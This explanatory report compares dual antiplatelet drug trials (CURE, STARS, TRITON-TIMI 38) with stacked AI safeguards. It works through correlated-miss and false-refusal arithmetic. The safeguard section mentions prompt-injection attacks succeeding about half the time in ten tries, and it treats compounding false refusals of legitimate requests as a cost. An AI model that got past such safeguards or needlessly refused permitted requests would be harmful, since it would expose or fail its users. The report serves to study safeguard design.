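# Dual antiplatelet therapy and layered AI safeguards: what a second protection adds and what it costs

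## How the two drugs work and how stacked protections are scored

Dual antiplatelet therapy (DAPT) combines aspirin with a P2Y12 inhibitor to keep blood platelets from clumping into clots. According to the review *GPVI inhibition*, doctors use it routinely in acute coronary syndrome, a heart attack or threatened heart attack caused by the sudden narrowing or blockage of a heart artery. Patients also take both drugs after a cardiologist widens a narrowed artery and inserts a stent, a small mesh tube that holds it open. The drugs act on different steps of clotting, so one may prevent a clot that would have formed if the patient took only the other. Taking both also makes dangerous bleeding more likely. Since the early 2000s, researchers have run large randomized trials to measure how much benefit and how much bleeding the second drug adds.

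AI developers stack protections for a similar reason. A chatbot may be trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate AI model may check its inputs and outputs. If one protection misses a harmful request, the other may still stop it. The drawback is that either one can also block a harmless request.

### From a torn artery wall to a clot

Platelets are small cell fragments without a nucleus that circulate in the blood. Most heart attacks start when a plaque, a fatty deposit in the artery wall, breaks open. *Stabilizing Role of Platelet P2Y12 Receptors in Shear-Dependent Thrombus Formation* lists what the break exposes: collagen, von Willebrand factor (a sticky protein), and several other substances that hold platelets or activate them.

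The review *Beyond COX-1* divides what follows into three steps. In the initiation step, passing platelets attach to the collagen and von Willebrand factor and stay long enough for the collagen to activate them. In the extension step, the activated platelets release chemical signals, including thromboxane A2 and ADP (adenosine diphosphate), and newly arriving platelets settle on top of the first layer. In the stabilization step, protein strands tie the platelets together. Much of this binding material is fibrin, the mesh that holds a clot in place. *Antiplatelet Monotherapies for Long-Term Secondary Prevention Following Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Laudani, Giacoppo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the large platelet surface speeds up the production of thrombin, and the burst of thrombin produces fibrin. A plug that blocks a heart artery cuts off blood to the muscle beyond it and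 causes a heart attack, while one that blocks an artery feeding the brain causes a stroke. Doctors class both as ischemic events, meaning harm from blocked blood flow.

Both drugs act on the extension step, which is a feedback loop. Thromboxane from one platelet activates its neighbors, and they make more thromboxane, as Patrono, Burn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Platelet activation, aspirin, and cancer*. By itself, ADP is a weak signal and causes only temporary clumping. According to *P2Y12 Inhibition beyond Thrombosis*, ADP matters because it amplifies and sustains the response to stronger signals such as thrombin and thromboxane.

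A knife cut also exposes collagen and sets off the same sequence, and the resulting plug stops the bleeding. Sim, Shiferawe and Wood (2023), in *Novel strategies in antithrombotic therapy*, conclude that every existing drug against clots carries some risk of bleeding because the same platelets and clotting factors form harmful clots and stop bleeding. People who lack working P2Y12 receptors bleed easily even without taking any drug. *P2Y12 Inhibition beyond Thrombosis* attributes both their bleeding and the benefit of P2Y12 inhibitors to the receptor's central role.

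### Aspirin and the P2Y12 inhibitors

An activated platelet releases arachidonic acid, a fatty acid, from its outer membrane. The enzyme COX-1 converts the acid in two stages into an intermediate, which another enzyme turns into thromboxane A2. Aspirin permanently disables COX-1 by attaching a small chemical group to one amino acid just below the pocket where the reaction takes place. Patrono and colleagues report that a daily dose of 30 to 100 mg suppresses more than 97% of COX-1 activity in platelets.

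Aspirin has a half-life of about 20 minutes, but one pill a day is enough because a platelet has no nucleus and can make hardly any new enzyme. Once aspirin disables a platelet's COX-1, it stays disabled for the rest of the platelet's life. Platelets live 7 to 10 days, and only some 10 to 12% of those in circulation are new on any given day. When people stop taking aspirin, their thromboxane output recovers over roughly ten days.

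Aspirin's effect on platelets also has a ceiling. In Add-Aspirin, a trial in cancer patients, 100 mg a day cut the breakdown products of thromboxane in urine by 77 to 82%, and Patrono and colleagues report that 300 mg did not cut them further. A doctor who wants stronger platelet inhibition therefore has to do something other than raise the aspirin dose.

ADP activates platelets through two receptors, P2Y1 and P2Y12. P2Y1 releases calcium inside the cell, which makes the platelet change shape and activates it briefly. P2Y12 has a longer-lasting effect, which Laudani and colleagues describe. When ADP binds to P2Y12, the receptor shuts down an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule that helps keep the platelet at rest. With less cyclic AMP, the platelet stays active, sticks more firmly to neighboring platelets, and releases more ADP and thromboxane, so the pathways the two drugs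 block are not fully separate. A P2Y12 inhibitor occupies or disables the receptor so that ADP can no longer trigger this sequence.

Three such drugs appear throughout the trials. Clopidogrel is inactive when swallowed, and the liver has to convert it in two steps. The active form then binds permanently, so its effect lasts as long as the platelet does. The conversion varies greatly between people, and as many as 30% of patients get less effect than they should. Prasugrel needs a simpler conversion and works faster and more predictably. Laudani and colleagues give an average drop in platelet aggregation of about 42% after a first dose, against 18% for clopidogrel. Ticagrelor is active as swallowed and doesn't bind permanently, which is why patients take it twice a day. Because clopidogrel's effect varies so much, the average result for the two-drug group in a clopidogrel trial includes some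 patients who had, in effect, little more than aspirin.

The case for combining the drugs dates from the end of the 1990s. Polo Friz, Molteni and Cimminiello (2015), in *The dogma of aspirin*, describe the aim as inhibiting platelets more efficiently by blocking different activation pathways at the same time.

The two drugs act on platelets by different routes, but both cause bleeding mainly by making platelets worse at sealing a wound. Low-dose aspirin roughly doubles the risk of bleeding from the upper gut. Aspirin blocks COX-1, which also helps produce substances that protect the stomach lining, but Patrono and colleagues think the loss of this protection is a minor cause of the bleeding at low doses, for two good reasons. Clopidogrel doesn't affect COX-1, yet it raises the risk by a similar factor. And in a trial with repeated endoscopy, 7% of older patients on 81 mg of aspirin developed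 ulcers within 12 weeks, against 6% on placebo, a difference that chance could explain.

### Relative and absolute risk

Trial reports express benefit and harm in a few standard measures, and reading one of them alone can easily mislead. One example is CHANCE, a trial that Polo Friz and colleagues discuss, which enrolled 5,170 people who had just had a minor stroke or a brief warning stroke. One group took aspirin. The other took aspirin and clopidogrel for 21 days and then clopidogrel alone. Within 90 days, 11.7% of the aspirin group and 8.2% of the other group had a new stroke.

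- The relative risk is the second figure divided by the first: 8.2 / 11.7 = 0.70. The second drug removed about 30% of the strokes.
- The absolute risk difference is the gap between them: 11.7 − 8.2 = 3.5 percentage points.
- The number needed to treat is 1 divided by that gap: 1 / 0.035, or about 29. Doctors had to treat 29 people for 90 days to prevent one stroke.

Many trials report a hazard ratio instead of a relative risk. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in the two groups over the whole follow-up. Here it was 0.68, close to the relative risk. For harms, dividing 1 by the absolute increase in risk gives the number needed to harm.

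The relative risk often stays about the same from one kind of patient to another, but the absolute difference depends on how much risk there was to remove. Patients with a tenth of the stroke risk of those in CHANCE would have a 1.17% risk on aspirin alone. At the same relative risk of 0.70, the second drug would lower that by 0.35 percentage points, and the number needed to treat would rise to about 286. As an invented example, the second drug might also raise major bleeding from 0.5% to 1% in all patients. (In CHANCE, moderate or severe bleeding was 0.3% in both groups.) It would then prevent 35 strokes and cause 5 major bleeds among 1,000 patients with the stroke risk seen in CHANCE. Among 1,000 of the low-risk patients, it would prevent 3 or 4 strokes and still cause 5 major bleeds, so it would probably be a bad idea for them.

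"Major bleeding" roughly means a bleed that threatens life or needs transfusion or surgery. The exact definition varies between trials, and counts made under different definitions can't be compared directly.

### Safeguards in layers

Engineers call stacking protections defense in depth. In AI, a safeguard or layer is one protective component, such as a filter, a set of fixed rules or a guard classifier (a separate AI model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful), and several on one system make a stack. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes developers as adopting this strategy and sorts the layers by when they act. First, training makes the model less likely to produce harmful output. Classifiers and other filters then work while people use the product, and monitoring afterwards helps to detect misuse.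 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses the term for society's own ability to absorb harm, but notes that there is little concrete evidence on how well measures to strengthen that ability work for AI.

People usually picture layered protections as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, an image from a model of accidents that James Reason published in 2000. Each slice is a protection, and each hole is a condition in which it fails. As Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. AI safeguards are known to have holes. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures, that attackers who hid instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when given ten tries against models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

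A safeguard can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a harmful request or action that it lets through. A false refusal is a legitimate request that gets no answer. In the simplest kind of stack any layer may block, and the two errors then combine in opposite ways, which Yang (2026) spells out in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*: the stack misses only if every layer misses, but a single layer is enough to raise a false alarm. (Other rules for combining layers exist, such as letting a cheap filter decide which requests get a closer look.)

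### What two layers miss together

The strategy has had surprisingly little arithmetic behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." The standard argument multiplies the layers' miss rates. If one layer misses 10% of harmful requests and another also misses 10%, both together should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. This is correct if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss too.

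Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the general case. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers on the same set of harmful requests, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The joint miss rate, the share that both let through, is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the multiplication argument. The second corrects it for the tendency to miss the same requests. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, the square root comes to 0.09, so the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. In 1,000 harmful requests, the first layer alone misses 100. What the second layer does with those 100 depends on ρ:

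| Correlation ρ | Joint miss rate | Caught by the second layer, of the first layer's 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 0.046 | 54 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

In the middle row, a second layer that catches 90% of harmful requests overall catches only 54% of those that the first layer missed. The stack therefore lets through 4.6 times as many harmful requests as multiplying the two layers' miss rates would suggest, though still less than half as many as one layer would. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that a positive correlation shrinks the gain from stacking without removing it. A second layer helps as long as it blocks any harmful requests that the first lets through.

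When the two miss rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1, so a moderate value can mean complete overlap. Suppose the first layer has a miss rate of 0.1 and the second 0.2. If the second layer misses everything the first one misses, adding it to the first is useless, but ρ is only 0.67. When ρ is negative, each layer is more likely than usual to catch what the other misses, and the joint miss rate is lower than the product of the two miss rates.

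Two layers can also have correlated failures without sharing any machinery. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests are hard to recognize, perhaps because of unusual wording, and that each layer misses 70 of those and 30 of the other 900. Each has a miss rate of 10%. If the layers fail independently within each group, they jointly miss about 49 hard requests and one easy one, 50 in all instead of 10, and ρ is about 0.44. Yang points out more generally that difficulty alone can make independently built components fail together. A measured correlation therefore shows how much protection a stack loses but does not identify the cause.

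Correlation between layers matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated, which is ten times as often as the single technique fails. Real stacks presumably fall somewhere in this very wide range.

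The formula is also limited to two layers that judge the same input side by side. Deployed layers often run one after another, and Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a layer that rewrites a request or adds text to it changes the input the next layer receives.

### How false refusals add up

Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of legitimate requests that two layers wrongly block. A legitimate request gets through only if both layers pass it. If the layers err independently, that happens with probability (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), and the stack's false refusal rate is

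1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If two layers each have a 5% false-positive rate and err independently, flagging whatever either one flags gives a combined rate of 9.75%. Medical testing has long used the same calculation. Doctors who diagnose a disease when either of two tests is positive find more of the sick but also alarm more healthy people. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the rates for this rule in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, assuming that the tests err independently. They note that researchers commonly make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another. Even without independence, the combined false-positive rate never exceeds the sum of the two individual rates, as *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* records.

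Small false refusal rates add up quickly across many layers. In *CivicShield*, a design for government chatbots, Patil (2026) estimates rates of between zero and 3.5% for each of seven layers. Under the any-layer rule, these compound to 7.8%, which Patil considers unacceptable for a public service. The estimates draw on earlier literature, not measurements of a working system, so the example shows little beyond how such rates combine.

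Correlated errors are an advantage on legitimate requests, because a second layer that wrongly blocks the same requests as the first adds few new refusals. If two layers each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests and their errors are perfectly correlated, together they still refuse 5%. An exact duplicate of an existing layer would therefore add no protection and no wrongful refusals, while layers that disagree a lot tend to add more of both. Correlation on harmful requests is separate from correlation on legitimate ones, and a designer would like the first to be low and the second high.

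The equivalent of a number needed to treat follows directly. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and two layers each miss 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly block 1% of the rest. If false refusals are independent, adding the second layer blocks about 9,900 more legitimate requests. If misses are independent too, it stops 90 more harmful requests, or one for every 110 extra false refusals. If misses are correlated at ρ = 0.4, it stops only 54, or one for every 183. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the harmful requests concern biological weapons and unreasonable if they concern rude jokes.

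### The question for the trials and the AI cases

The comparison between the two fields is this report's own. A miss corresponds to an ischemic event and a false refusal to a major bleed, but the match is imperfect. Bleeding is the drug's intended effect happening in the wrong place, whereas a better classifier might avoid a false refusal. The patient who takes the second drug also bears both risks, while most of the people a safeguard turns away are not the people it protects.

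The question in both fields is whether a second protection that works differently from the first adds as much as independence predicts, and what drawbacks it has. Alotaibi and Ahmed insist that one has to verify that two safeguards fail on different inputs, rather than infer it from how different they look. In principle, this is simple to check by running both safeguards on the same requests and counting the ones that both miss. Drug trials can't do this, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient in the same months on aspirin alone. The closest equivalent is to compare event rates between groups of patients. If a P2Y12 inhibitor by itself would prevent a fifth of ischemic events, independence in this looser sense predicts that adding it to aspirin will prevent a fifth of the events that still happen on aspirin.

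## Adding clopidogrel to aspirin after a threatened heart attack: the CURE trial

The CURE trial, published in 2001, compared aspirin plus clopidogrel with aspirin alone in 12,562 people with an acute coronary syndrome. Doctors already gave aspirin and a P2Y12 inhibitor for a few weeks after inserting a stent, and CURE tested whether a much wider group would benefit from taking both for months. We need an estimate of each drug's effect on its own to judge whether clopidogrel added as much as it should have.

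### Aspirin and clopidogrel on their own

Trials of aspirin after a heart attack go back to 1974, when researchers in Cardiff gave aspirin or a placebo to 1,239 men who had recently had one. Deaths were about 25% lower on aspirin, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The review *Preventing premature cardiovascular mortality* cites a later pooled analysis that included 16 trials in people who already had vascular disease. Serious vascular events (heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular causes) occurred at 6.7% a year on aspirin and 8.2% a year without it. Aspirin therefore prevented roughly one event in five (a rate ratio of about 0.81).

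An older, broader analysis of 195 trials of antiplatelet drugs, mainly aspirin, had a similar result. *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, the protocol of a later trial, reports that serious vascular events happened to 10.7% of treated patients and 13.2% of the others, while 1.1% and 0.7% had major bleeds outside the skull. That is about 25 fewer events and 4 more major bleeds per 1,000 people treated. The balance is much less favorable for people without vascular disease. In six trials of such people, aspirin lowered the yearly rate of events only from 0.57% to 0.51%, or by 6 events per 10,000 people, and the extra bleeding offset the gain.

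The best evidence for clopidogrel comes from a comparison with aspirin, since by the 1990s doctors could hardly give such patients a placebo alone. CAPRIE, published in 1996, enrolled people with a recent heart attack, a recent ischemic stroke or narrowed leg arteries that caused symptoms. Polo Friz and colleagues report that the rate of heart attacks, ischemic strokes and vascular deaths was 8.7% lower on clopidogrel than on aspirin, a small difference that was barely statistically significant. The reduction also seemed to vary by disease. It was 22.8% in people with narrowed leg arteries but 7.3% in those with a recent stroke, and the 7.3% reduction could be due to chance.

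### A stent trial with two different second drugs

By the time CURE began enrolling in December 1998, there was already good evidence that adding a second drug to aspirin could help, at least in people with a new stent, and that the choice of drug mattered a great deal. *A clinical trial comparing three antithrombotic drug regimens after coronary-artery stenting* (Leon, 1998) reported the results of STARS, in which 1,653 patients took one of three treatments after successful stent placement. One group took aspirin alone. Another took aspirin and warfarin, which reduces the liver's output of several clotting factors and so slows the formation of fibrin. The third took aspirin and ticlopidine, an older P2Y12 inhibitor closely related to clopidogrel.

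The main outcome combined the events within 30 days that a clot in the stent would cause: death, a heart attack, a repeat procedure at the same spot, and a clot visible on an X-ray of the artery.

| | Aspirin alone | Aspirin and warfarin | Aspirin and ticlopidine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 557 | 550 | 546 |
| Main outcome | 20 (3.6%) | 15 (2.7%) | 3 (0.5%) |
| Bleeding complications | 10 (1.8%) | 34 (6.2%) | 30 (5.5%) |

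Warfarin and ticlopidine both work differently from aspirin, and each roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. For every 1,000 patients, adding warfarin prevented about 9 events, though chance could easily explain that difference, and caused 44 bleeding complications. Adding ticlopidine prevented about 30 events and caused 37 bleeding complications. Working differently from aspirin was therefore not enough to make warfarin a good second drug. Clots in a new stent seem to depend heavily on platelets, and warfarin does not block their response to ADP.

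The 85% reduction with ticlopidine is far larger than the reduction from aspirin or clopidogrel alone in the trials of people with vascular disease. Only three events occurred in the ticlopidine group, so the true reduction could be much smaller. STARS also had no group on ticlopidine alone, so we can't tell from it whether the two drugs reinforced each other or whether ticlopidine would have prevented most of these clots without aspirin.

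Most of ticlopidine's advantage came early. The American College of Cardiology's *Stent Antithrombotic Regimen Study* (2010), a summary of the trial, gives longer-term results for a somewhat different combination of death, larger heart attacks and repeat procedures on the treated artery. At nine months, 14.9% of the aspirin group and 10.6% of the ticlopidine group had had such an event, a gap of 4.3 points, compared with 3 points for the main outcome at 30 days. Ticlopidine had no clear effect on restenosis, the slow narrowing of a stented artery as tissue grows back into it. This makes sense because restenosis comes mostly from tissue growth, not clots.

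### The design of CURE

CURE tested clopidogrel plus aspirin in patients who mostly had no stent. *Effects of Clopidogrel in Addition to Aspirin* (Yusuf, Zhao and Mehta, 2001) describes the trial, which ran at 482 centers in 28 countries. Doctors classify acute coronary syndromes by the trace of the heart's electrical activity. If a part of the trace called the ST segment is raised, a clot has usually blocked an artery completely. CURE enrolled patients without this sign, whose arteries are more often only partly blocked. About three quarters of them had unstable angina, meaning new or worsening chest pain from poor blood flow, and the rest had a suspected heart attack.

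Patients entered the trial within 24 hours of their first symptoms. Half took a large first dose of clopidogrel, 300 mg, to speed up its effect, and then 75 mg a day. The other half took a matching placebo. Everyone was also supposed to take 75 to 325 mg of aspirin a day, and 94% were still doing so at their last visit. Treatment lasted 3 to 12 months, averaging 9. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking clopidogrel.

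The trial left out people at high risk of bleeding, so its bleeding rates are probably lower than those in ordinary practice. The organizers had planned to enroll 9,000 patients but raised the target to about 12,500 because events were rarer than expected. After the first 3,000 patients, they stopped enrolling people who had neither an abnormal ECG nor raised blood markers of heart damage.

Yusuf and colleagues counted a bleed as major if it was substantially disabling, caused loss of sight, or required a transfusion of at least two units of blood. A major bleed was also life-threatening if it met any of these conditions:

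- it killed the patient
- it lowered hemoglobin, the oxygen carrier in blood, by at least 5 grams per deciliter
- it lowered blood pressure so far that the patient needed intravenous drugs to support the heart
- it required surgery
- it was a bleed inside the skull that caused symptoms
- it required at least four units of blood

Minor bleeds were any others that led the patient to interrupt the study drug.

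An independent board reviewed the results while the trial was running. At its second formal review, the benefit had crossed the threshold at which the board could consider stopping early. The board recommended continuing to the planned end to get a clearer picture of whether major bleeding could cancel out the benefit. This was a good decision for anyone who wants to weigh the benefit against the bleeding, since a trial that stops as soon as the benefit is clear usually has too few bleeds to estimate the harm well.

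### Events prevented and bleeds caused

The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes, which occurred in 11.4% of patients on aspirin alone and 9.3% of those on both drugs. The published relative risk is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.72 to 0.90. It differs slightly from the 0.82 obtained by dividing the two percentages, presumably because it takes account of when events happened.

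| Outcome | Aspirin and placebo (6,303 patients) | Aspirin and clopidogrel (6,259 patients) | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 719 (11.4%) | 582 (9.3%) | 21 fewer |
| Heart attack | 419 (6.7%) | 324 (5.2%) | 15 fewer |
| Cardiovascular death | 345 (5.5%) | 318 (5.1%) | 4 fewer |
| Stroke | 87 (1.4%) | 75 (1.2%) | 2 fewer |
| Major bleeding | 169 (2.7%) | 231 (3.7%) | 10 more |
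| Life-threatening bleeding | 112 (1.8%) | 135 (2.2%) | 4 more |
| Minor bleeding | 153 (2.4%) | 322 (5.1%) | 27 more |

Doctors therefore had to treat about 47 people for an average of nine months to prevent one event, and about one person in 99 had a major bleed because of the second drug. Most of the benefit came from fewer heart attacks. There were also fewer deaths and strokes, but chance could explain each difference.

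Of the 62 additional major bleeds in the clopidogrel group, 39 were not life-threatening, and the increase in life-threatening bleeds could have been due to chance. Fatal bleeds were no more common with clopidogrel (11 patients, against 15 on placebo). The additional major bleeds were mostly in the gut or where doctors had punctured an artery to reach the heart.

Yusuf and colleagues also counted the bleeds again using definitions from two earlier heart trials, and found little or no excess with clopidogrel. Under the TIMI definition of major bleeding, which covers mainly bleeds inside the skull and very large falls in hemoglobin, 68 patients on clopidogrel and 73 on placebo had a major bleed. Under the GUSTO definition of severe bleeding, the counts were 78 and 70. CURE's own definition showed a 38% increase in major bleeding, which the TIMI count alone would miss. The results differ because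 clopidogrel added a substantial number of bleeds that needed a transfusion, but few or none of the most severe kind.

Benefit and harm both started early and continued. Within 24 hours of the first dose, patients on clopidogrel already had fewer events, if episodes of severely reduced blood flow to the heart are also counted. Clopidogrel reduced cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks by about 10 per 1,000 patients after 30 days and about 19 per 1,000 by the end of the trial, so about half of this benefit came in the first month. Major bleeding was similar, with about 5 extra bleeds per 1,000 in the first month and 6 over the rest of the trial. The first month of treatment therefore gave far more protection than a later month did, but it also caused more bleeding.

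When Yusuf and colleagues split the patients into three groups by risk, clopidogrel prevented about 16 events per 1,000 patients in the low-risk group, 29 in the middle group and 17 in the high-risk group. These figures are noisy, and the relative benefit may well have been the same in all three groups. Still, they are a reason not to assume that absolute benefit always rises with risk.

The main practical difficulty with clopidogrel arose in patients who had bypass surgery. The drug permanently disables a platelet's P2Y12 receptors, so patients who stop taking it need several days to make enough new platelets. Among patients who stopped the study drug more than five days before surgery, major bleeding was no more common with clopidogrel than with placebo. Among those who stopped later, 9.6% of the clopidogrel group had major bleeding, compared with 6.3% of the placebo group. This difference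 narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is consistent with how the drug works.

### The dispute over routine use

GPnotebook's *CURE trial*, a reference page for family doctors, cites a 2002 article that concluded CURE did not justify routine use of clopidogrel in these patients. The article appeared in the *Drug and Therapeutics Bulletin*, a British publication that advises doctors on prescribing. By the article's calculation, treating 100 patients for about nine months prevented two cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or strokes and caused one major bleed.

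Gerschutz and Bhatt (2002), in *The CURE trial*, had argued the opposite a month earlier: that the findings supported routine long-term use, partly because the benefit was in addition to aspirin's. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved clopidogrel for this purpose that February. Bhatt had received research funding from the two companies that sold clopidogrel, which also paid for CURE. That is a reason to read the favorable interpretation with some care, though the critics relied on the same numbers.

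The disagreement was partly about how bad a major bleed is compared with a heart attack. If the two were equally bad, clopidogrel would still prevent about 11 more events than it caused per 1,000 patients. A heart attack can permanently damage the heart, while many of the additional major bleeds required a transfusion and left no lasting harm, so the benefit probably outweighed the harm by more than two to one. But the drug did not clearly save lives, and it caused 27 additional minor bleeds per 1,000 patients that led people to interrupt their treatment.

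The stronger objection was to making the combination routine. Gerschutz and Bhatt themselves pointed out that CURE mostly enrolled patients at hospitals that did not send them early for a stent or bypass, whereas many American hospitals did. Patients at those American hospitals would often also receive powerful intravenous antiplatelet drugs, and nobody knew how much they would bleed with clopidogrel added. Some would need bypass surgery within days, and surgeons would have to wait for the clopidogrel to wear off. Patients in CURE also had clear signs of heart trouble, unlike most people who come to a hospital with chest pain.

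The PCI-CURE substudy partly answered the worry about stents. It followed the 2,658 patients whose doctors opened a narrowed artery during the trial, usually with a stent. In the next 30 days, 4.5% of those on clopidogrel and 6.4% of those on placebo died of cardiovascular causes, had a heart attack or needed another urgent procedure on the same artery. Clopidogrel did not significantly increase bleeding. More than 80% of both groups took an open-label P2Y12 inhibitor after the procedure, according to GPnotebook, so the difference probably reflects treatment before it. Doctors chose who had the procedure after the trial began, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

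Doctors eventually sided with the supporters of routine use. In 2015, Polo Friz and colleagues described aspirin plus clopidogrel as the long-established standard of care after an acute coronary syndrome. But the critics' caution about extending the result to other patients was reasonable. The combination did much less for stable patients in CHARISMA, and adding aspirin to clopidogrel after a stroke did more harm than good in MATCH.

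### Predicted and observed benefit

CURE makes it possible to run the independence test, at least roughly. Aspirin leaves about 0.81 of the events that would happen without treatment. In CAPRIE, clopidogrel left about 0.91 of the events that happened on aspirin. Clopidogrel alone should therefore leave

0.81 × 0.91 = 0.74

of the events that would happen without treatment. In other words, it would prevent 26% of them. If the drugs act independently, clopidogrel should also prevent 26% of the events that still happen on aspirin, and the predicted relative risk in CURE is 0.74.

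If, at the opposite extreme, clopidogrel would have prevented every event that aspirin prevents, plus a few more, then patients on both drugs would do exactly as well as patients on clopidogrel alone. The predicted relative risk in CURE would be 0.74 / 0.81, or 0.91, the same as in CAPRIE.

| | Relative risk of adding clopidogrel to aspirin | Events prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if the drugs act independently | 0.74 | 30 |
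| Observed in CURE | 0.80 | 21 |
| Predicted if their benefits overlap completely | 0.91 | 10 |

Taken at face value, the results show that clopidogrel gave 70 to 80% of the benefit expected if the two drugs failed independently. That shortfall would fit somewhat correlated failures. Such a correlation is biologically plausible because ADP and thromboxane each make platelets release more of the other, and because neither drug stops a clot that forms mainly through thrombin.

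However, the confidence interval for CURE runs from 0.72 to 0.90, which just includes the prediction for full independence (0.74) and just excludes the one for complete overlap (0.91). The predictions are uncertain too, especially since the CAPRIE difference was only just distinguishable from zero, so the data are consistent with anything from no overlap to a lot of it.

Differences between the trials can also skew the comparison, and not always in the same direction. The pooled aspirin trials and CAPRIE included many people whose main problem was a stroke or narrowed leg arteries, while everyone in CURE had an acute heart problem. The CAPRIE average of 8.7% includes a much larger benefit in people with narrowed leg arteries, so the patients with a recent heart attack, who were most like those in CURE, very likely gained less than the average. If clopidogrel is only as good as aspirin in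 such patients, the relative risk expected under independence is 0.81, almost exactly the 0.80 found in CURE.

CURE may also have understated the combination's benefit. About 46% of patients in each group stopped the study pills for more than five days at some point, often before surgery or another procedure. Most patients who had an artery opened, including those in the placebo group, then took a P2Y12 inhibitor openly for two to four weeks. Both made the groups more alike. Clopidogrel's weak effect in some patients also lowered the average benefit, but it did the same in CAPRIE, so it affects the prediction as well as the result.

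The trials also counted slightly different outcomes, since CAPRIE included only ischemic strokes and CURE also included strokes from bleeding. The older pooled analysis of aspirin found a 22% reduction instead of 19%, and using it would lower the prediction from 0.74 to 0.71.

A better test would randomly assign similar patients to aspirin, clopidogrel, both or neither, in the same hospitals over the same months. Doctors could not ethically run it, because a quarter of the patients would go without a treatment that prevents about one event in five. Without such a trial, the apparent shortfall in CURE is weak evidence of overlap. CURE provides stronger evidence that most of clopidogrel's benefit remained when patients were already taking aspirin.

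A similar calculation for bleeding is even rougher. In the older pooled trials, antiplatelet drugs, mainly aspirin, raised major bleeding outside the skull from 0.7% to 1.1%, a ratio of about 1.6. If clopidogrel alone has a similar effect and the two drugs act independently, adding it to aspirin should multiply major bleeding by about 1.6 again. In CURE the ratio was 1.38, with a confidence interval of 1.13 to 1.67. Yusuf and colleagues described the excess as similar to what aspirin alone causes. The definitions of bleeding differ, so these numbers are not good evidence that the drugs' harms overlap more, or less, than their benefits do.

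### A stronger second drug

CURE did not test whether a more powerful P2Y12 inhibitor would do better than clopidogrel. Wiviott, Braunwald and colleagues (2007), in *Prasugrel versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes*, tested this in TRITON-TIMI 38, which enrolled 13,608 patients who were about to have an artery opened, nearly all with a stent. All patients were to take aspirin. Half added clopidogrel at the same doses as in CURE, and half added prasugrel, starting with 60 mg and then taking 10 mg a day. Treatment lasted a median of 14.5 months. Eli Lilly and Daiichi Sankyo, the makers of prasugrel, sponsored the trial.

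Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 12.1% of the clopidogrel group and 9.9% of the prasugrel group, a hazard ratio of 0.81. As in CURE, almost all of the reduction was in heart attacks. Prasugrel also reduced clots in stents by about half, from 2.4% to 1.1%. Replacing clopidogrel with prasugrel prevented 22 events per 1,000 patients, about as many as adding clopidogrel to aspirin did in CURE, although the patients and the length of treatment differed.

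Prasugrel and clopidogrel block the same receptor, so this additional benefit came from blocking it faster, more completely and more consistently, rather than from a new mechanism. This complicates the independence test. If clopidogrel adds less to aspirin than predicted, the two pathways may overlap, or clopidogrel may simply be a weak drug.

Prasugrel, the stronger drug, also caused more bleeding than clopidogrel. TIMI major bleeding unrelated to bypass surgery rose from 1.8% to 2.4%, or about 6 more bleeds per 1,000 patients. In CURE, adding clopidogrel had not increased major bleeding under the TIMI definition, so prasugrel seems to have caused a more dangerous kind of bleed. Fatal bleeding rose from 5 patients to 21. Among the few patients who had bypass surgery, major bleeding affected 13.4% on prasugrel and 3.2% on clopidogrel.

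Wiviott and colleagues prespecified a measure of overall benefit and harm that counted death from any cause, heart attack, stroke and major bleeding. It favored prasugrel, with 12.2% of patients affected compared with 13.9% on clopidogrel. The measure treats a nonfatal major bleed as equal to a heart attack, which is a reasonable way to weigh benefit against harm but not the only one. Total deaths were nearly the same, with 188 on prasugrel and 197 on clopidogrel.

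Prasugrel's effects differed widely between patients. After seeing the results, Wiviott and colleagues looked for groups in which the harms matched or outweighed the benefits. They found no net benefit in people aged 75 or older or in those who weighed less than 60 kg, perhaps because the standard dose has a stronger effect in smaller or older people. Among the remaining patients who had never had a stroke or a brief warning stroke, prasugrel lowered the main ischemic outcome by 26%, and the increase in major bleeding was no longer statistically significant.

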